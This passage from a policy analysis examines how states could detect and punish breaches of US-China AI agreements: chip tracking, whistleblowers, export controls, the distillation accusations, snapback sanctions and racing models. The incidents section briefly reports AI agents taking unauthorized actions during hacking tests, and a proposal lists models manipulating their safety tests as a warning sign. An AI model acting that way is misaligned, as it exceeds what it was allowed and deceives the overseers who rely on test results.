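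A secret training run resembles the bomb program. Its victim is the rival government that kept the limit and is falling behind without knowing it. If the new model is dangerous, ordinary people everywhere may be victims too, but they can't feel a model being trained. By Dai's reasoning, the parties to a training-compute limit should either watch each other or create an inspectorate, and an unverified agreement leaves only the first. (The theory is about who does the monitoring. Dai does not claim that the arrangements states choose catch every violation.)

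Victims may notice a banned use of AI. A hospital knows when someone has attacked its computers, though it may not know who did it or whether they used AI. If a government uses a forbidden system on its own citizens, the case resembles a human rights abuse, and campaigners would have to do most of the work of exposing it. But victims of a military strike could not tell whether an officer had approved it.

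### What outsiders could learn on their own

The table gives a rough idea of what each source of information could reveal without agreed inspections.

| Source | Training-compute limit | Ban on a type of use | Duty to report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and supply chains | How much training a country could do | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Satellite and power data | Where the large data centers are, and their approximate size | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless there is visible damage |
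| Intelligence | Possibly the run itself, or plans for it | Possibly orders and plans | Possibly an incident that officials are discussing |
| Whistleblowers | The run, if someone who worked on it talks | The use, if someone objects to it | An incident that a company or government hid |
| Published models and papers | A rough estimate of the computation used | Sometimes the use itself | Little |
| Incidents that harm outsiders | That an unknown, powerful model exists | The use, if the victim can trace it | That a government kept quiet about something |

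The search for a breach should probably start with chips. Few companies can make the specialized chips used for frontier training, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking them instead of hoping to spot secret data centers. The United States already collects some of this information through export licensing. Since 19 November 2026 it has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires one for most sales of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The license applications should give Washington a better idea of how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington won't learn much from them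 about chips made in China, and Beijing will learn nothing about the chips American companies own.

Even a perfect count of chips shows only what a country could do. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes 100,000 chips about 290 days. A country with a million such chips could complete the run with about 8 percent of a year's capacity, and the count would be the same whether it did or not. Counting works better against a country with few chips, since it may not have enough for a forbidden run. Fewer countries are in that position when the limit is lower. At 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, a run would take a thousand of these chips only about a month.

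Satellites can photograph large data centers and their power lines, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. A data center may be training a new model or answering customers' questions, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reliably show which if a government were trying to hide it. The Krasnoyarsk radar was easier to identify as a breach because its location was itself the violation. Governments could make AI breaches similarly visible by limiting the size of data centers, but this would also restrict a great deal of lawful computing.

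Intelligence agencies could in principle learn about any of the three kinds of breach, for example by intercepting a message about a forbidden run or recruiting someone who worked on it. Baker and colleagues count this as a separate layer of verification that a country may be able to run alone, but they consider its effectiveness unclear and its findings hard for third parties to check. The difficulty of checking the findings matters a good deal for the view that agreements constrain states by making penalties easier to organize. The US accusation against Sudan shows what happens when a government says it knows about a breach but doesn't publish the evidence.

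Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs to be effective, while Baker and colleagues say that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 500 people know and each has a one in a thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance that someone talks that year is 39 percent. With 50 people it is 5 percent. This assumes that they decide independently, which is too optimistic if the same fear or patriotism keeps them all quiet. The Soviet germ weapons program was huge, but Pasechnik did not defect until 1989. American AI companies would probably find it harder to keep a large secret, because their staff change jobs and talk to reporters, so whistleblowers may expose American breaches sooner than Chinese ones.

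### What published models and papers give away

Once a company has released a model's weights, anyone can see how many parameters (the values a model learns) it has. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. But developers often don't disclose the amount of data. If outsiders knew only that it was between 10 and 40 trillion tokens, their estimate would range from 0.6 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and they could not tell whether the developer had kept to a limit of 10²⁵.

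A model's abilities are an even less reliable sign of a breach. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A surprisingly good model may therefore come from a better design, or from distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). A government that had secretly broken a limit could also choose not to release the model.

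Papers can reveal a type of use more directly. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) drew on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents in which researchers described using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to build systems for China's defense. No agreement between the US and China prohibited this, so the researchers had less reason to hide it. An agreed ban would give states a clear rule to cite, but it might also lead researchers to stop publishing the evidence.

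### Incidents that nobody else sees

Breaches of a duty to report incidents are easy to detect when the incident harms someone abroad. If one country's AI system broke into another's banks and the victims traced it, the first government's silence would be fairly good evidence of a breach. But many incidents have no effects outside the laboratory where they happen. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) says that on 4 August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents during controlled tests of hacking ability. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. The public knows about these actions because the institute chose to publish them. If the same thing had happened inside a military laboratory, other governments would have needed a spy or a whistleblower to learn of it.

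These private incidents may be the most worth reporting, since reporting them could warn other developers before the same fault hurts anyone, but they are also the ones a government can most safely keep secret.

### Is "unverifiable" a lasting condition?

If governments did agree to inspections, Scher and Thiergart write, inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras. It is harder to verify that chips in a known data center are not taking part in a forbidden run. The owner could keep a register of what its chips did, and a verifier could repeat some of the work to check the register. But the verifier would need a data center that both countries trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also describe a secure processor that would sit beside each chip and check its work against what the owner declared.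 They estimate that one version, which would fit existing chips, could be ready in less than two years. Most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, divide the problem into checking that declared work is what the owner says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could eventually do both:

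- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could probably get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but turning those ideas into tested devices would take more work.

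These plans are for large-scale computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, also describes verifying some agreements with special hardware and a shared, trusted data center as workable. It rates the prospects as much worse for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed regulation faces severe political obstacles. A promise to keep military action under human control may therefore stay unverifiable for longer than a limit on training compute.

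Interest in verification has grown in 2026. On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop verification together without waiting for political trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, appeared on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. It examines approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and says they vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

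The technical obstacles look temporary, at least for large training runs, but the proposals of 2026 call for much the same research as those of 2024. The political obstacle is that giving a rival enough access to reassure it also exposes secrets, and that problem may last longer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of nuclear inspections, suggests starting with an incomplete system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted to. An agreement without verification could at least fund that work.

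### The distillation accusations

In September 2026 the United States publicly accused Chinese companies of copying American AI by distillation. The case shows how attribution works when there is no agreed rule. On 8 September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have made millions of requests to models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and trained their own models on the answers. They call this the "core" of the companies' strategy and say it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they don't say that Beijing ordered it.

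The supposed victims had noticed first. Earlier in the year, OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and on the same day Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, according to Fox News. Anthropic made similar complaints. The White House made the accusation itself in April, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. This almost exactly matches the pattern Dai describes in trade, where companies detect the harm and their government makes it public. The AI companies could detect the campaigns because the requests went to their own computers.

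China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the charges had no legal basis and that distillation is a common practice that American companies use too, some of them on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry offered talks and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the Chinese companies.

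China could respond to the distillation accusations by saying that no rule forbids the practice, a defense it did not use against the hacking charges of 2018, when it disputed only the facts. The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique and objects mainly to the breach of American companies' terms of use. Foreign ministries in Europe and Asia have little reason to defend another country's customer contracts. They may have even less because American AI companies face lawsuits for training on other people's work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out.

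The advisory called for a coordinated response that included allied nations. No group of governments seems to have backed the accusation, unlike in 2018, when one backed an accusation of hacking. Xi's state visit went ahead later in September, and the two governments announced their AI dialogue.

The companies' own defenses may have achieved more than the accusation. Z.AI missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, one anonymous source told The Business Times. The new American licensing rule could delay that model further. The rule also threatens Moonshot, which expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. But the Commerce Department's announcement (BIS 2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around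 existing chip controls and does not mention distillation. The rule also applies to Chinese companies that nobody has accused, so it is hard to read as a penalty for copying.

An agreed rule would probably have strengthened Washington's argument more than its evidence. If China had promised to prevent large-scale distillation, it could not have called the practice normal, and Britain or Japan could have cited the same promise if China had made it to them too. Washington would still have had to show that the Chinese government knew and failed to act, which US agencies call only "likely". It would also have relied on companies that could see the requests arrive, and a secret training run would produce no such requests.

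## Would a penalty be large enough, and soon enough?

If the United States or China breaks an agreement and most governments believe the evidence, other states have to find something that the violator would hate to lose and that they can take away without too much harm to themselves. They also have to act before the violator gets what it cheated for. Frontier AI makes both harder, since a forbidden model might take less than a year to train and some leaders may think it worth almost any penalty.

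### What is left to withhold from China

Advanced chips are the natural thing to withhold from a government that has broken a limit on training, but the United States already restricts China's supply for other reasons. Its rule of 19 November 2026 sets a low threshold above which data centers that serve Chinese companies need a license. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Data centers already above it have 90 days to get a license.

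The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). If the new rule works, Washington will have taken away much of this computing power before China has promised to limit anything, so it can't threaten to take it away later if China breaks a promise.

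The United States still has some leverage over China's access to chips. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the restrictions, so stricter policing would still hurt. They add that Chinese companies may legally build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also opened a legal route for chip sales to China. It limits shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to users in the United States. Washington could stop any sales that still go through this route.

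Chinese experts argue that American pressure could speed up China's shift to its own chips, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look futile. But if the experts are right, China will depend less on American chips each year the controls last, and withholding them will become a weaker penalty.

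A government can make an existing control usable as a penalty again by first lifting it. The United States could relax some chip controls if China agreed to a limit on AI training, and reimpose them if China broke the agreement. But China would have the better chips in the meantime.

Besides restricting technology, governments could use tariffs or financial sanctions. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. China's economy is about eight times as large as Russia's, so comparable measures against China would badly hurt the countries that imposed them.

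### What anyone could withhold from the United States

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could cripple American AI by stopping exports, but it is hard to imagine any of them doing that to punish the United States for training too large a model. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that etch them, and two of the three main suppliers of their memory are South Korean. But all three countries depend on the United States for their defense, the Netherlands through NATO. Europe could more plausibly keep American AI services out of its market, though its own companies would lose the use of them.

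China has more freedom to act. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite. The Straits Times reports that China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. China has also responded quickly to smaller American measures. In June 2026, it imposed export controls on ten American companies in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, 2026, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*).

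In November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the United States over a new chip rule, which it said departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended a suspension of its controls on gallium and other minerals, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. China was waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule, and Xi wanted stable relations before a party congress in 2027. American presidents held back sanctions over hacking for similar reasons. Neither government seems to punish the other when it wants something else more.

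### Which side third countries take

The chip rule also shows how third countries behave when one of the two powers makes demands at the other's expense. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, said the day before the rule took effect that its data centers had to comply (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). By 1 December, its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was accepting the rule for American companies but rejecting limits on other foreign investors (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Singapore said it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

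Both countries were responding to the United States, a supplier they can't easily replace, rather than punishing China for breaking an agreement. Okun and Viterale (2026) write in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that companies in Singapore and Malaysia have tried to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology systems, which is getting harder. Where Washington controls the supply, it can obtain a good deal of cooperation without an agreement. An agreement would matter more to China if it wanted help against the United States, because China has fewer ways to compel other countries.

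China has also begun to punish those who help with penalties. In August 2026 it barred Chinese companies and individuals from doing business with seven American companies and organizations, six of them over their part in American sanctions related to Xinjiang, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026). The same package tightened export controls on drones and included a security review of imported printers, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). In the earlier example, a government that stood to gain 3 or lose 2 by joining a penalty needed a 40 percent chance of success. If Chinese retaliation took away another 2 whether or not the penalty succeeded, the government would need an 80 percent chance.

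With so few material penalties available, a violator's main loss might be its reputation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training computation signed by China and the members of NATO, who can't switch off each other's chips. In this deliberately pessimistic case, material penalties are minor and "the main reason to comply is the reputational cost of a violation". Finke assumes this rather than showing it. He adds that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, which he says is uncertain. A country whose AI could do nearly all the work its partners used to do might care much less about its reputation with them.

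### How much is a lead worth?

Whether any of these penalties could deter cheating depends on what the cheater expects to gain. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the first state with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would completely dominate the others. If he is right, that state could ignore sanctions or force other governments to lift them, so the threat of a later penalty would hardly deter cheating.

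*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument and concludes that racing is irrational, for three reasons. If superintelligence would leave rivals defenseless, nuclear-armed rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A hurried project is also more likely to lose control of what it builds. Even if it keeps control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions.

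They therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With p for the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10p, while racing is worth

2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. Checking could provide that much confidence even if it were far from perfect, and Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be necessary.

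This result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the other's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, the state should race however much it trusted its rival. Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that races because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. That government needs reassurance about its rival, which a threat to punish it for racing would not provide.

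A public promise can make cheating embarrassing, but they think no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Their case for doing without enforcement still relies on something like it, the prospect of war, which they suggest might be "enforcement enough". Fear of a rival's missiles would deter states with or without an agreement, but an agreement might help by making clear which projects would provoke an attack.

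A middle position comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which concerns chips that could prove how their owners had used them. In their model the only penalty is that the other side stops complying too. This needs no coalition, so free riding isn't a problem, and it could begin at once. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, while losing the race or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. Let V be the value of winning, x the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first to cheat wins if it doesn't. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

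V × (1 − x) × w < 1.

The table uses Aarne and Petrie's illustrative values.

| Value of winning (V) | Chance of catastrophe (x) | Cheating pays if the cheater's chance of winning (w) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If others discover cheating quickly, w may be close to 50 percent, because both sides then race from similar positions. A long secret head start could push w much higher. If w is 90 percent, cheating is worth about 1.2 with the values in the first row, so an outside penalty would have to take away a fifth of what the agreement is worth to the state. If the winner could ignore that penalty, it would fall only on a cheater that lost the race, and in this model such a state has nothing left for a penalty to take away.

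Aarne and Petrie admit that their model simplifies some things. States would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, which makes racing more tempting than the model suggests. A cheater with a long lead could also reduce the danger by using part of that lead to work on safety. Neither point strengthens the case for outside penalties. Such penalties are most likely to change a decision when a lead is valuable but not decisive, because the violator will still need customers and suppliers afterwards.

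### When the penalty comes too late

The penalties in the historical cases were rarely both quick and heavy. Governments expelled Russian diplomats within weeks of the Salisbury poisoning, but the expulsions did Russia little harm. The European Union imposed sanctions over Chinese hacking 19 months after the joint accusation. The sanctions on Russia in February 2022 were an exception. Governments could impose them within days partly because they had spent weeks preparing after American intelligence warned of the invasion.

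Suppose a forbidden training run takes nine months and other governments discover it after six. If they need six months to agree on sanctions, the sanctions arrive three months after the run has ended. If they have settled the consequences beforehand and need only one month, the sanctions arrive with two months of the run left, when the violator would still save something by stopping.

Once the model exists, nobody can reliably take it away. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. The violator could offer to delete the model, but outsiders could not be sure that it had deleted every copy. A later penalty could still limit how much the violator uses the model, because running millions of copies takes many chips, and chips wear out and become obsolete. However, such a penalty would take years to have much effect.

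Finke's figures suggest that governments might have little time to act. He assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a secret project lasting a year could easily reverse that lead. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so Finke recommends letting members leave a training limit with four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement starts building. Nearly three quarters of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. But a short notice period would also give the other members little time to respond to a withdrawal.

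### Consequences agreed in advance

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing more AI research by themselves, models trying to manipulate their safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When the signs showed danger growing faster than the safeguards, both countries would have to slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying makes sense.

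This proposal deals with the delay better than a plan to punish a finished model, because the obligation begins earlier. But apart from chip use, most of the signs would appear first inside a laboratory. A government that wanted to keep going could hide them or dispute what they meant, so the proposal needs independent evaluators or something like them.

The UN sanctions on Iran are an example of a penalty agreed in advance. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted them in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, a party to the deal could report that Iran was seriously failing to keep it. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025.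 A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned a month after the report.

The snapback made the vote easy, but the penalty came late and not every state accepted it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the United States abandoned the deal. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, nearly every other member of the Council said it had lost the right to. By the time the Europeans triggered it, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Russia and China then called the return of the sanctions invalid. The arrangement also depended on inspectors, who had measured how far Iran was over the limits.

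The United States and China already have some suspended penalties against each other. China banned exports of certain minerals to the United States in December 2024, in retaliation for chip controls, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. The United States suspended one of its export rules for almost exactly the same period, according to the Federal Register (2025). Each government could restore its measure by letting the suspension expire, which a Chinese scholar quoted by The Straits Times called a "re-escalation switch". The two governments could make future suspensions depend on an AI promise as well as on trade. Each could then penalize the other for breaking the promise without help from other countries, but either could still reimpose its measure over an unrelated dispute.

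The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), where Wagman chaired a group on risk, works differently. Its roughly 40 members set standards against money laundering. The standards are not a treaty, but experts from other countries assess how well each country meets them, and the FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks then examine transactions with a listed country more closely or stop doing business there, because they fear fines and losses. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country goes on the milder list.

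Once the list exists, governments don't have to agree on each sanction, and banks have little reason to free ride because they are protecting themselves. Nanos and colleagues report that banks similarly put loans for some data centers on hold after the November chip rule. A list of countries that had broken an AI agreement might lead cloud companies and investors to be just as careful.

But powerful countries have mostly escaped the list. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating on identifying the real owners of companies, but never listed it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but repeatedly declined Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. The FATF also carries out thorough assessments, which an agreement without verification would lack.

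### A coalition built around chips

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would go much further and build penalties into membership. Its proposed coalition would include the United States, China and the countries that dominate the chip supply, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Members would put their AI chips in monitored data centers and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. They would restrict AI services from those countries, but share computing power and technical help with countries that joined. If anyone, member or not, moved toward superintelligence, the response could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks on the project, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware.

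This addresses the problem of delay, since disabling a data center can stop a training run before it ends. The proposal is also designed to work with close verification, including inspections at 24 hours' notice when there is credible concern. The coalition would be strongest against countries with few chips. If the United States or China broke the agreement, the other would have to lead the response against a nuclear power with many chips. The MIRI team recognizes that a state might "dash for the finish line", and that others might join the race if they doubted they could stop that state.

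It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program as examples of how the world could treat violators. North Korea has suffered badly from the sanctions but still has its nuclear weapons. A similar failure with AI would be worse if, as the MIRI team believes, a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

### When heavier penalties keep states out

Heavier penalties can also make an agreement less attractive to join, even for a government that means to comply, because it may fear a false accusation. Suppose an agreement is worth 4 to a government that complies, before counting the risk of penalties, and that this government has a 5 percent chance of being punished wrongly. It will join only if the penalty is below 80, because 5 percent of 80 is 4. If cheating raises the chance of punishment to 20 percent, it adds 12 to the government's expected loss at a penalty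 of 80. No penalty the government would have accepted beforehand can deter it if it would gain more than 12 from cheating.

Halving the risk of a false accusation to 2.5 percent would let the penalty rise to 160, enough to deter gains of up to 28. Better evidence therefore makes heavier penalties acceptable, but states have less of it under an unverified agreement. The American misreading of Iraq before 2003 gives any government good reason to worry about false accusations.

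Rules about leaving can have the same effect. Under the MIRI plan, a departing member would spend 12 months helping to neutralize its largest clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards if it raced. These rules would make it much harder to cheat by withdrawing, but they would also require the United States and China to give up a freedom that great powers usually keep.

### Three promises compared

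Under the earlier condition, a penalty deters if its size (P), multiplied by the chances of discovery (d), attribution (a) and a joint penalty (r), exceeds the gain from cheating (G). Delay reduces the penalty to tP, where t is the share that arrives while it can still hurt. All values below are illustrative, and the first and third promises are hypothetical.

| Promise and situation | d | a | r | t | P | Expected penalty | G | Does the penalty deter? |
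|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents: a minor one | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Report incidents: a humiliating one | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 0.84 | 3 | No |
| Human control of nuclear use: leaders want it anyway | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 0.25 | −5 | No need |
| Human control of nuclear use: leaders want to automate | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 5 | No |
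| Training-compute limit: cheating looks safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | 60 | No |
| Training-compute limit: cheating looks 20% likely to end in disaster | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 100 | 3 | −12 | No need |

For incident reports, the result depends on how embarrassing the incident is. The penalty is small because few governments would do much about a late phone call. But for a minor incident, the promise can determine whether a leader reports. Without it, silence breaks no rule, and a and r might be only 0.4 and 0.1. The expected penalty would then be 0.16, less than the 0.5 gained by staying silent. This is the only row where the penalty-coordination view explains why a leader complies. For a humiliating incident, the penalty would have to be about 36, which is hard to imagine for a failure to report.

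The promise about nuclear weapons depends on whether leaders want to keep it. If they think that letting software decide whether to use these weapons would endanger their own country, they don't need a threat. But if they come to believe that automation would help their forces survive a surprise attack, the penalty needed to deter them would have to be above 1,000, 20 times the figure in the table, because discovery is so unlikely.

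The training limit is the most sensitive to what leaders believe about AI. In the last two rows, cheating brings a gain of 60 if all goes well and a loss of 300 if it ends in disaster. With x for the chance of disaster, it is worth

60(1 − x) − 300x = 60 − 360x.

With an expected penalty of 3, cheating stops being worthwhile when x is above about 16 percent. If every penalty arrived in time, the expected penalty would rise to 10, but the threshold would fall only to about 14 percent. A large improvement in enforcement would therefore change the decisions only of leaders whose estimates lay between those two figures. But leaders who raised their estimate of the danger from 10 to 20 percent would no longer want to cheat. These results assume that complying avoids the disaster, which it might not if a rival were racing too.
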